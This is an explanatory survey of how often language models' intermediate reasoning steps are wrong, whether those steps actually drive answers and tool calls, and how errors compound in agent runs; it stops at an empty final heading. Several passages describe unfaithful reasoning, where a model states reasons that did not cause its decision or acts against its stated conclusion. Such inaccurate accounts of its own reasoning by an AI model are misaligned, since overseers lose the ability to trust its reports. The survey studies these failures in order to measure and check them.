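# How reliable are a language model's intermediate reasoning steps as grounds for action?

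## How a language model reasons and acts in steps

A large language model is a program that continues text. When given a problem, it often writes intermediate steps before it writes an answer or sends a request to other software, such as a request to run a search, change a file or pay a customer. Researchers call the intermediate text a chain of thought, and a request that software carries out a tool call. A step is one unit of the chain, usually a sentence or a calculation, though studies divide the chain differently. People read the steps to judge whether to trust the answer or request, but software often acts on it without anyone reading any of the text. How safe that is depends partly on how often the steps are wrong. It also depends on whether the steps affect the action that follows, which isn't obvious, and on what safeguards could keep a bad step from causing harm, such as a wrong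 payment.

### One token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. For a question q, a chain of thought with tokens c₁ to cₙ, and an answer a (treated as one token to keep the formula short), the probability of the whole output is

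P(c₁ | q) × P(c₂ | q, c₁) × … × P(a | q, c₁, …, cₙ)

In the last factor, the answer depends on the question and on everything the model wrote in between. Once the model has written "33 days", that text becomes input, just like the question, and nothing in the procedure marks it as a guess. The model may write a correction later, but the mistake stays in the text.

The question q also appears in that last factor, so the model can reach its answer through the written steps, directly from the question through unwritten computation inside the network, or through some mixture of the two. Writing a step down allows it to influence the answer but doesn't guarantee that it will.

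### From worked examples to agents

The usual way to prompt a model in 2021 was to show it a few questions with their answers and then ask a new question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added reasoning steps to the sample answers. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the sample answer explains that the cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The new question asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included reasoning steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Eight such examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models of the day on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Smaller models did not improve, and their reasoning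 steps were fluent but illogical.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the reasoning itself helped, or something that came along with it. When the models wrote the reasoning after the answer, they did about as well as with no reasoning at all, and they did no better when they wrote a row of dots instead. So the text had to come before the answer and have content. This is decent evidence that the chain as a whole mattered, on average, for math problems in those models, but it doesn't show whether any particular sentence in a chain did. A correct answer didn't show that the steps were correct either. Of 50 chains that ended in a correct answer, two had reached it by coincidence, and Wei and colleagues warned that there was "no guarantee of correct reasoning paths".

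A chain of this kind draws only on the prompt and on what the model absorbed in training. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) let the model look things up as it reasoned. PaLM-540B wrote a thought, then an action such as a Wikipedia search, then received an observation (the first five sentences of the page), and repeated these steps until it gave an answer. Formally, this enlarged the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action in A reaches the outside environment and brings back an observation, whereas a thought in L only lengthens the context, the text the model works from, so that c becomes (c, thought). A wrong thought can therefore do damage outside the conversation only through a later action, which is why it is useful to put a check between the two.

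When the model could look things up, it invented less but failed in other ways. Yao and colleagues read 200 runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of plain chain of thought and none of ReAct's. But ReAct made more reasoning errors, sometimes repeating the same thought and action in a loop, and in 23% of its failures the search found nothing useful. Overall, it scored slightly lower than plain chain of thought on HotpotQA (27.4% against 29.4%) and higher on Fever, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia (60.9% against 56.3%).

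Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens*, still call ReAct the canonical example of an agent loop. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined what made ReAct prompts work on tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game about household chores. Performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, not on interleaving thoughts with actions or on what the thoughts contained. Even swapping in synonyms could disrupt it. The study tested models imitating a couple of examples in a prompt, so its findings do not necessarily apply to models that learned to reason in training. Still, it was an early sign that an agent can write sensible thoughts next to sensible actions without the thoughts producing the actions.

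Developers now train models to write long reasoning before they answer, usually through reinforcement learning. These reasoning models attempt many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes how the developer MiniMax does this on long agent runs, for work that can take hundreds of interleaved reasoning and action steps. For bug fixes, MiniMax runs tests on the repaired code. Such tests score the repair, but by themselves they don't penalize a false sentence written on the way to a repair that works.

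### The loop today

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, meaning the ordinary code that builds the prompt, runs the tools and keeps the loop going. The model only writes text, which the harness turns into actions.

Google's developer guide *Thought signatures* gives an example of the exchange between a model and its harness. A user asks for the status of flight AA100 and, if the flight is delayed, a taxi two hours before departure. The harness sends the model this request with a list of available tools, and the model replies with a call to the flight-status tool. The harness runs the call, then sends a second request containing everything in the first, the call, and its result, which is that the flight is delayed and departs at 12 PM. The model replies with a call to book a taxi for 10 AM. The third request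 repeats this record and adds the booking confirmation, and the model writes its final message. Because each request includes the record of earlier steps, an error in that record can affect every later step.

Reasoning can appear before each of these calls or only before the first. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* illustrates both with a user who asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. In one version, Anthropic's model Claude reasons once at the start, calls a calculator, and then queries the sales database without writing anything before the query. In the other, it reasons again after the calculator returns 7,500 and after the database returns 5,200. Anthropic calls the second pattern interleaved thinking, and its current models do it automatically. They can also skip the reasoning when a request looks simple, so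 some tool calls still have no written reasoning to inspect.

Providers differ in how long they keep the reasoning in the model's input, and their practices have been changing. The reasoning stays in the input within a single turn, which runs from the user's message to the finished reply. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers must send it back with each tool result, complete and unmodified. Older models mostly dropped it between turns. OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 leave out the reasoning from earlier turns by default, while the GPT-5.6 models include it. Anthropic made the same switch with Claude Opus 4.5 and, in its mid-sized line, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the newer models, a miscounted date in the reasoning can therefore stay in the input long after the turn that produced it. An older model would have carried forward only what it told the user, which may not have included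 the date.

Customers do not see the reasoning itself. Anthropic never returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but on the newest models the field is empty by default. OpenAI also supplies a summary only on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement, with encrypted "signatures" carrying the reasoning from one request to the next. Some recent Claude models also write short progress updates for the user before a tool call. These are separate from the reasoning and are also summarized before the user sees them. The exceptions are models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that its open-weight gpt-oss models return the full text by default, which makes such models convenient for experiments in which researchers alter a step and observe the effect.

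A manager who approves an action based on a summary is reading one model's paraphrase of another model's reasoning, and the paraphrase can leave out an error. She also can't fix an error she does spot by rewriting the line. Yao and colleagues could correct a ReAct agent midway by editing its thoughts, but Anthropic does not let developers edit the reasoning they send back.

### A refund, and four questions

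Suppose a shop refunds any order if the customer asks within 30 days of delivery. On 6 December a customer asks for a refund, and the shop's agent looks up the order and finds that it arrived on 3 November. The agent writes that 27 days of November remained after the 3rd, that six days of December bring the total to 33, and that the request is too late because 33 is more than 30. It refuses the refund. If it had written 17 instead of 27, the total would have been 23, and it would have paid the refund after applying the rule correctly to the wrong number. The payment software would have reported success. This would be a silent failure, which is an action that has the wrong effect but raises no error. The shop might discover the mistake when it next did its accounts, or it might never discover it.

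Four separate questions apply to that run:

1. Is the step correct?
2. Did the step affect the conclusion?
3. Did the action match the conclusion?
4. Could a check have caught the error?

Suppose the shop has a single check. Before the agent sends any refund or refusal, ordinary code independently counts the days and compares the result with what the agent is about to do.

The count of 23 is then only a failure of correctness. The conclusion follows from the count, and the payment matches the conclusion. The code gets 33 and blocks the payment.

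Now suppose the agent writes 33 and refuses, but would also have refused at 23 because the customer's angry message made a refusal more likely. Every sentence in the record is true, the outcome is right, the action matches the conclusion, and the check works. But the conclusion didn't depend on the count, so when an equally angry customer writes in on day 23, the agent wrongly refuses again.

The agent might instead count 33, conclude that it should refuse the refund, and then call the refund tool anyway. Every step before the call is correct, so someone who read only the reasoning would miss the error, but code that checks the action would catch it.

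A system can fail the fourth question even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the agent correctly counts 33 days and refuses the refund on that basis, but the shop never installed the check. The result is the same as it would be with the check, but the next miscount will cost money. Even an installed check can miss some errors. If the warehouse recorded the delivery date as 3 November but the parcel came on the 13th, the agent and the code both count from the wrong date and get 33. The true figure is 23, and the customer was owed a refund.

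### Correct is not the same as faithful

That last error is a reason to define a correct step strictly, as one that is true and follows from what it relies on. The arithmetic from 3 November was valid, but the step was still false. Whether the model used a step doesn't affect whether the step is correct. Faithfulness is a separate property. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer or action, whether or not the reasoning is true. The agent that counted 23 and paid because of that count reasoned faithfully but wrongly. The reasoning of the agent that wrote 33 was correct but not faithful, because the agent refused on account of the angry message.

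The count can be checked against a calendar. Checking whether the reasoning is faithful requires a causal test, because the text itself is in doubt and rereading it more closely won't help. One such test is to change 33 to 23 in the agent's reasoning, let it continue, and see whether the refusal becomes a payment. Even if it does, the tone of the message may also have influenced the decision without being mentioned. Rosen and Rosen point to work by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave plausible explanations that left out features that had driven the prediction.

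Which property the shop needs depends on how it uses the text. If its software takes the number 33 and applies the 30-day rule itself, the number has to be correct, and how the model arrived at it hardly matters. But if a manager reads a hundred past refusals to decide whether the agent can handle the next thousand alone, the stated reasons have to be the ones that led to the refusals. She can learn very little about what the agent will do with the next customer from true sentences that had no part in those decisions.

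## How often intermediate steps are wrong

Suppose the shop's agent miscounts the days and pays the refund. Its reasoning might run to four steps:

1. The order arrived on 3 November.
2. 17 days of November remained.
3. With six days of December, that makes 23 days.
4. 23 is less than 30, so the refund is due.

Step 2 contains the error: the number should be 27. How many of the four steps count as wrong depends on who marks them and by what rule, which is also why published error rates differ so much.

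### Ways of marking a step

Experts who read every step need a rule for judging the steps that follow a mistake. Under a strict rule, any step that builds on a wrong step is also wrong, so the agent got three of its four steps wrong. If the experts judge each step on its own, only step 2 is wrong, because the later calculation, 17 + 6 = 23, is correct.

Some researchers label only the first error, which here is step 2. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) did this for physics solutions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They counted any false claim as an error, even one the model later dropped, but not an approach the model tried properly and then abandoned. In a pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step it was in. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to first-error labels because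 the first error in a proof is often trivial, such as confused notation, while the error that invalidates the proof comes later. Their experts therefore read the whole proof and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones.

Ordinary software can check arithmetic by recomputing each calculation from the numbers on the page. It would find nothing wrong with the refund, because step 2 shows no calculation to recompute and the sum in step 3 is right.

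Finally, another language model can act as a judge and mark the steps. Judges are cheap enough to use on hundreds of thousands of steps, but someone has to measure how often their marks match people's.

### Steps marked by people

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote exam-style solutions without tools, mostly to open-ended problems that call for more than a short answer. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They applied the strict rule and also failed any step that relied on a result without enough support. They marked 58% of the steps correct.

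Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions (one in 18) were right throughout. That is still more than one would expect if errors fell on steps at random. The solutions averaged about nine steps, so at the average rate of 58% correct per step, fewer than one in a hundred would be entirely correct (0.58⁹ < 0.01), and Claude Sonnet 4's rate was below average. Its errors must have clustered, which the strict rule encourages by counting one mistake as several. The chance of a new mistake at any given step was therefore lower than the 42% of steps marked wrong.

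In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as correct, wrong or neutral. The runs came from five models, ranging from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, and the tasks included web research and customer-service conversations. Each step was one whole message from the agent, including any tool call. The neutral label covered reasonable moves that got nowhere, such as opening a valid link that returned an error. Steps that depended on an earlier mistake also counted as wrong until the agent corrected the mistake.

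Across the four sets of tasks, 3.8% to 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, compared with 31.9% to 64.6% in failed runs. In the research tasks, the first error often came at the first step, frequently because the agent wrote an invalid tool call. In the customer-service tasks, it tended to come later, when the agent broke a policy or misread a new request.

Agents with a higher share of correct steps didn't necessarily succeed more often. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five models but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before making more mistakes.

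### How well models mark steps

Pandit and colleagues compared 29 automatic verifiers with their human markers. Most were general models prompted to act as judges, and the rest were process reward models, which developers train to score individual steps. The main measure was balanced F1. If a verifier accepts a share *a* of the correct steps and rejects a share *r* of the wrong ones, its score is

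2*ar* / (*a* + *r*)

on a scale that runs to 100. A verifier that approves everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 50.

GPT-5 scored 85.8, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.4, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 18.4. The weak verifiers failed by approving nearly everything. For example, one open model approved a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had proved a claim at a single point and then asserted it in general. Locating the first error was harder, and GPT-5's score fell to 69.7.

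Later models have not all been better at this. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the step-marking test with GPT-5.4, which scored 85.3, about the same as GPT-5. With the paper's own, more elaborate prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. On advanced university mathematics, Kong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% with an explanation that matched the experts' analysis.

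When an AI judge flags an error, it is often right. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts confirmed 26 of the 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in proofs by an Opus model, but this doesn't show how many errors the judge missed. Extra evidence can help a judge find errors. In *FaithSieve* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right verdict on 72% of a set of olympiad-style proofs, either identifying the first wrong step or recognizing that there was none. A system that broke the proofs into smaller parts and gave GPT-5.4 formal evidence about them raised this to 81%.

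A judge that is given a supposed answer may grade a solution more on its final answer than on its steps. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven judges solutions that ended in a wrong answer and told them that this answer was correct. The share of solutions in which the judges flagged errors was 66 percentage points lower than when they saw the same solutions with the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer.

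### Long reasoning marked by a panel of models

The *Hard2Verify* solutions were write-ups, so their errors are the ones left after any private reasoning that came before. Wang and colleagues studied much longer texts called traces, which are complete records of a model's reasoning. They ran nemotron-3-super, an open-weight model, 64 times on each of the 30 problems in the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, where every answer is a whole number. The 1,920 traces averaged about 13,000 tokens. Software split them into 295,453 steps, starting a new one wherever a sentence ended just before a blank line.

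A panel of four other open-weight models read each trace, listed its defects, and combined their findings into one verdict that rated each defect neutral, minor, major or fatal. A panel of the same four models plus nemotron-3-super had scored 80.2 on *Hard2Verify*. It found 75% of the steps that people had marked wrong, and about 80% of the steps it flagged were ones people had marked wrong.

The panel flagged 8,711 steps in the AIME traces, or about 3%. One defect can cover several steps. Traces with a correct answer averaged 0.99 defects, of which 0.17 were fatal, while traces with a wrong answer averaged 4.86, of which 2.31 were fatal. The average for correct traces is a little misleading, because the panel found a defect worse than neutral in only 505 of those 1,536 traces. It found one in 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers.

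So the flags track whether the answer is right. This is weaker evidence about the steps than it seems, because a panel that can solve the problem itself may notice a wrong answer and then look harder for a defect to explain it. Wang and colleagues did not check the AIME flags against human labels, but they found indirect evidence that the flags had useful content. When nemotron-3-super tried the flagged problems again, it got 71.2% right given only the locations of the defects, and 76.2% right given the panel's descriptions and severity ratings as well.

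### Wrong steps behind right answers

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports that 50% to 69% of correct answers, depending on the model, were reached through flawed reasoning. The study covered 10,734 traces from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B on math word problems, science questions, and questions that combine facts from several passages. Its introductory example is a model that is asked for 15% of 80, multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The answer is right only because two mistakes cancel out. The multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16.

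That range depends on the Reasoning Integrity Score, which is the average score of the steps in a trace. Three judges (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) scored each step 1 if it was fully correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong, and each step received the majority score. Advani called a trace flawed if its average was below 0.8. Advani tried cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flawed reasoning and avoiding false alarms.

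If judges mark each step of the refund on its own, the steps score 1, 0, 1 and 1. The average is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 cut-off, so the trace counts as flawed. If the agent had begun by correctly restating the 30-day rule, the trace would have five steps and average exactly 0.8. It would then pass, despite the same miscount and the same wrong payment. The 50–69% is therefore the share of traces that scored below 0.8, and it can't be converted into a share of wrong steps.

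The rate also varied widely by task, from 44% for Mistral on the math problems to 84% for Qwen on the questions that combine facts. Advani suggests that Qwen's longer chains gave it more chances to go wrong, but a longer chain doesn't by itself lower an average. The judges agreed with each other fairly well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.657, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), though judges can make the same mistakes.

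Newer and much larger models did better on harder questions. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions chosen to be difficult for AI. Physicists and AI models labelled the solutions separately, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step.

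Only two of those 24 errors undermined the argument for the answer. In one, the model had to count certain values below 14 and wrongly reasoned that two of them, about 11.79 and 11.85, were equal. Both were below 14, and the count was still right. The other 22 errors were in side remarks, in explorations or passages the model later repaired, or in calculations where the slip was too small to matter. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) also reports that wrong steps rarely affect the final answer in the reasoning models it examined.

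Small slips are still common in some current models. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025, since updated with 2026 models) uses 150 templates for engineering problems. Each template is a program that picks the numbers, writes the question, and computes every intermediate quantity, so the correct values are known exactly. An arithmetic check recomputes the calculations a model displays. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 98.7% on final answers, and the check flagged a slip in 14.3% of its responses with correct final answers. For the other models, that share ranged from 0.6% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 23.2% for Qwen3-235B. But Qwen displayed about ten checkable calculations per response and DeepSeek about three, so the check had more chances to flag a slip in Qwen's responses. A domain expert confirmed 171 of 189 flags.

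Automatic checks also miss most of the wrong steps that people find. Fifteen engineering experts marked 300 responses from five other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found 178 wrong steps in responses with correct final answers. All but three were calculation errors, which should be the easiest kind for software to detect, but the arithmetic check and a judging model together found only 36% of the wrong steps. The true share of correct answers that contain a wrong step is therefore probably higher than the flag rates.

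The checks did even worse when Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules or formulas in otherwise clean responses without changing any numbers. The checks that used no judging model caught none of them, and each of four judging models caught at most about a third. An arithmetic check would also miss the error if an agent counted 33 days correctly but misstated the refund window as 60 days.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

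| Study | Models and task | Unit marked | Marked by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | Three frontier models of 2025, olympiad problems | Step of a written solution | People, strict rule | 42% of steps wrong |
| Fan and colleagues | Five models up to GPT-5, tool use | Whole agent message | People, with a neutral label | 3.8–14.0% of steps wrong in successful runs, 31.9–64.6% in failed runs |
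| Wang and colleagues | nemotron-3-super, AIME 2026 | Passage of about 85 tokens | Panel of models | About 3% of steps flagged |
| Advani | Three 7–8B models, math and question answering | Whole trace, from the average of its steps | Three judging models, cut-off of 0.8 | 50–69% of correct answers flawed |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three frontier models of 2026, physics | Whole solution, from its first false step | Physicists and models | 16% of correct answers contain a false step |
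| Gull and colleagues | Eleven models, engineering | Displayed calculation | Software | 0.6–23.2% of correct answers flagged |

The 42% from *Hard2Verify* and the 3% from *Reasoning Jury* are both error rates for steps in competition mathematics, but they aren't directly comparable. The first is for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and the second is for nemotron-3-super, but the problems, the markers and the size of the steps also differed. The *Hard2Verify* solutions had about nine large steps each, while the AIME traces in *Reasoning Jury* had about 154 small ones. If software cut one wrong step into ten pieces and only one piece contained the mistake, the error rate for that passage would fall from 100% to 10% without any change to the reasoning.

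The rates for correct answers have the same problem. Advani's 50–69% and the 16% from Yeadon and colleagues suggest that stronger models reason more soundly, which is plausible, but the studies also used different questions, markers and definitions of a flaw. A single false step was enough to put a physics solution among the 24 counted as flawed, while a small model's trace could contain a false step and still pass if it was long enough. To learn how often its refund agent miscounts, the shop would have to mark a sample of that agent's own steps rather than average these figures.

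### The strongest models of late 2026

No human-marked error rate appears to exist yet for the reasoning steps of the strongest models of late 2026. One obstacle is that the raw chain of thought is hidden, so outsiders can mark only what the model includes in its reply.

The nearest substitute comes from formal proofs about computer programs. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five models on 200 pairs of programs, asking them to prove that both programs in each pair behave the same. The models wrote their proofs in a format that let software check each step and the connections between steps. GPT-6.1-Sol's first proof passed on 94% of the pairs and Claude Opus 5.5's on 54.5%. When explaining themselves in ordinary language, GPT-6.1-Sol correctly judged 100% of the pairs to be equivalent and Claude Opus 5.5 91%.

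The 54.5% is a poor measure of how often Opus's steps were false. In 58 of the 200 cases its first response was malformed, and in 23 it left a premise unconnected to the rest of the proof. The software refuted one of Opus's assumptions in only seven cases, compared with two for GPT-6.1-Sol. After feedback from the checker, more than 97% of the proofs from both models passed.

False steps appeared in the ordinary-language explanations. One pair of programs drew a row of pixels in a fractal image. Opus correctly concluded that the programs were equivalent, but it wrote that the variables x and y each had the same value in both programs at the start of every pass through the main loop. They did not, because one program reset them at the end of each pixel and the other at the beginning of the next. In a run that Wang, Miltner and Chen reconstructed by hand, the second pass began with (x, y) at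 (0, 0) in one program and (5, 0) in the other. When Opus had to prove the same result formally, it replaced the false claim with a correct one that treated the first pixel, the gap between pixels, and the end of the row as separate cases.

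## What happens after a wrong step

The false claim in Opus's account of the fractal programs did no harm, because the conclusion was right anyway. Other errors invalidate every later step. The simplest way to estimate the damage is to assume the worst case, where one wrong step makes the whole task fail.

### When every step has to be right

If a task has N steps and each is right with probability p, the chance that all of them are right is pᴺ. At 99% per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length H at which the chance of success falls to s:

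H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps when per-step accuracy p is 99%, and at 693 steps when p is 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point in p therefore makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

Repairing errors helps as much as avoiding them. If the agent, or something that checks it, catches and fixes 90% of the errors, the 1% error rate falls to 0.1%, and 100 steps succeed about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). This assumes that repairs never spoil a correct step.

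But a 90% repair rate is too optimistic for a model working alone. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, describes a comparison of three models that tried to correct themselves without outside help. GPT-3.5, which was right 66% of the time at first, fixed 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model, which was right 94% of the time at first, fixed only 16.7%, perhaps because its few errors were harder to fix. A repair rate of 16.7% would raise the 37% in the example only to about 43%.

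All of these figures depend on three assumptions: that the error rate stays the same from the first step to the last, that one error doesn't make another more likely, and that every step matters equally. Sinha and colleagues use this simple model only for illustration, and the evidence goes against all three.

### Error rates over long tasks

To test whether the error rate stays constant, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, so it didn't need to plan or recall facts. The models answered without writing any reasoning. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, still made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, 86% of the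 runs would have had no mistakes by then.

The models became less accurate as the task went on, and Sinha and colleagues looked for the cause by changing the record of earlier turns. When every earlier answer was correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text caused part of the decline. Putting wrong answers into the record lowered accuracy further, even in very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 that were almost perfectly accurate when the record was correct.

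Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 held up even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. But their input left out the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic keep that reasoning by default, so the result may not apply to them. Reasoning also made much longer tasks possible. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which would mean about one error in 10,000 steps if the error rate were constant. The next best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 432 numbers.

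On real tasks, the pattern is less clear. Toby Ord argued in 2025 that a constant failure rate fitted data from METR, a group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In 2026, he concluded instead that the rate falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success against task length cannot establish such a fall. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and each kind has its own constant failure rate. Runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, so most runs that last an hour are on easy tasks. The overall failure rate then falls, even though the rate within each run stays constant.

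Zhao also ran a more direct test, using a chain of small calculations in which each result fed into the next. The first 24 steps were identical whether the task had 24 steps or 48. Qwen3-8B, reasoning before it answered, got all of those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. With gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps instead of 48. The same steps can therefore be harder when they begin a longer task. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

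When Zhao restarted Qwen3-8B at step 25 with the correct value, its error rate returned to that of a short task. Checking a result partway through and restarting from it may therefore prevent later errors as well as catch earlier ones. *LEAD* (2026) similarly reports that models could carry out long puzzles reliably only when the puzzles were broken into parts, and that larger models made fewer errors per step but their errors still compounded.

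### Whether agents recover

A step is also more likely to be wrong when the step before it was wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,518 agent runs on software repairs, terminal tasks, and biological data analysis. In the software runs, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In the terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

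This doesn't prove that each error caused the next. A hard task produces more wrong steps, so they will often be next to each other even if they are unrelated. The rewritten records in the addition task are better evidence of a causal effect, but that effect appeared only in models that weren't trained to reason first.

After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. The rate was 72% for software tasks and 19% for terminal tasks, which made up most of the sample. The software agents were worse at noticing their mistakes and overlooked 76% of them in their reasoning, but failing tests and error messages exposed many of these. The terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less feedback to help them fix it. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap in success rates to this difference in feedback. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other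 ways.

These recovery rates make a large difference in the example of 100 steps that are each 99% likely to be correct. About 37% of runs contain no mistake. If 72% of the other runs recover, 82% of all runs succeed. If only 19% recover, the figure is 49%.

An agent may also fail to act on evidence of its mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the evidence. When agents did respond, they usually retried or made a new plan, but no response completely removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

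A Claude model annotated these runs, and nobody has measured its agreement with human annotators. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover. Still, the annotations give a reason to doubt that returning an agent to an earlier saved state would be enough. Wang and colleagues judged that doing so would have worked in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, and the agent would have repeated it.

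### Errors that the answer never uses

Most wrong steps in a trace, the long text that a reasoning model writes before it answers, are not essential, so the simple model is also wrong to treat every step as essential. *ReasoningFlow* showed this by turning traces into graphs. It cuts a trace into short pieces, usually sentences, and labels each one as a plan, a fact, an inference, a conclusion or one of four other types. It then draws arrows from earlier pieces to later ones. For example, an "infer" arrow runs from a premise to its result, and an "attack" arrow runs from a claim to a later one that contradicts or corrects it.

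Suppose the refund agent writes that 17 days of November remained, adds six, and gets 23. It then writes, "Wait, November has 30 days, so 27 remained," gets 33, and refuses the refund. Infer arrows lead from 27 to 33 and from 33 to the refusal. Arrows from the mistaken 17 lead to 23 and to the correction, but the refusal doesn't use 17 as a premise.

Four researchers worked on the graphs of 31 traces by hand, and Gemini models then did the same for 1,260 traces from five models. Another Gemini model judged whether each inference in the math and science traces was correct. Among the wrong steps written by the three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B), 79.6% did not connect to the final answer, 6.0% fed into an answer that was still right, and 14.4% carried through to a wrong answer.

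The 14.4% figure is a share of erroneous steps, not of traces, and a long trace may contain many errors. When an error reached the final answer, that answer was wrong about seven times in ten.

The share of unused errors also depends on drawing the arrows correctly. The best Gemini model's arrows matched the human ones only moderately well, with an F1 score of 0.65, where 1 is perfect. A missing arrow could make an error look unused when the answer relied on it. Even correct arrows describe how the text reads, not what happened inside the model. *ReasoningFlow* compared the arrows with a measure of how much hiding one step changed the model's predictions for a later one. This measure was not significantly better at recovering the arrows than linking each step to its nearest neighbours.

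One reason so many errors go unused is that reasoning models check their work as they go. *ReasoningFlow* counted 19.1 checks of intermediate steps per trace and 6.1 checks of a finished answer. Earlier studies concentrated on checks of the finished answer and found that most restate it, right or wrong. Checks of intermediate steps are more useful. When one led a model to explicitly correct a step, 84% of the new versions were right, compared with 64% of the originals. The new versions were also more likely to help produce a correct final answer (20% against 5%). But most of the steps the models "corrected" (64%) were already right.

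More checking isn't always a good sign, though. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) tested models on whether any combination of true and false values could satisfy a logical formula. On the same problems, wrong traces from Llama3-8B were about half as long as correct ones from Qwen3-14B, contained proportionally more repetitive checking, and settled on an answer earlier. The repetition also distinguished Llama3-8B's wrong traces from correct ones by the larger Llama3-70B, so it wasn't only a difference in style between model families.

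When a formula had no solution, Llama3-70B often tested candidate solutions and wrongly gave one as the answer instead of proving that none existed. Prompting it to divide the problem into cases and look for contradictions raised its accuracy from 13.3% to 85%. The whole approach was wrong in the failed traces, so fixing a single step would not have been enough. Rahman and colleagues likewise found no single turning point in about 43% of failed agent runs.

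### Changing a step on purpose

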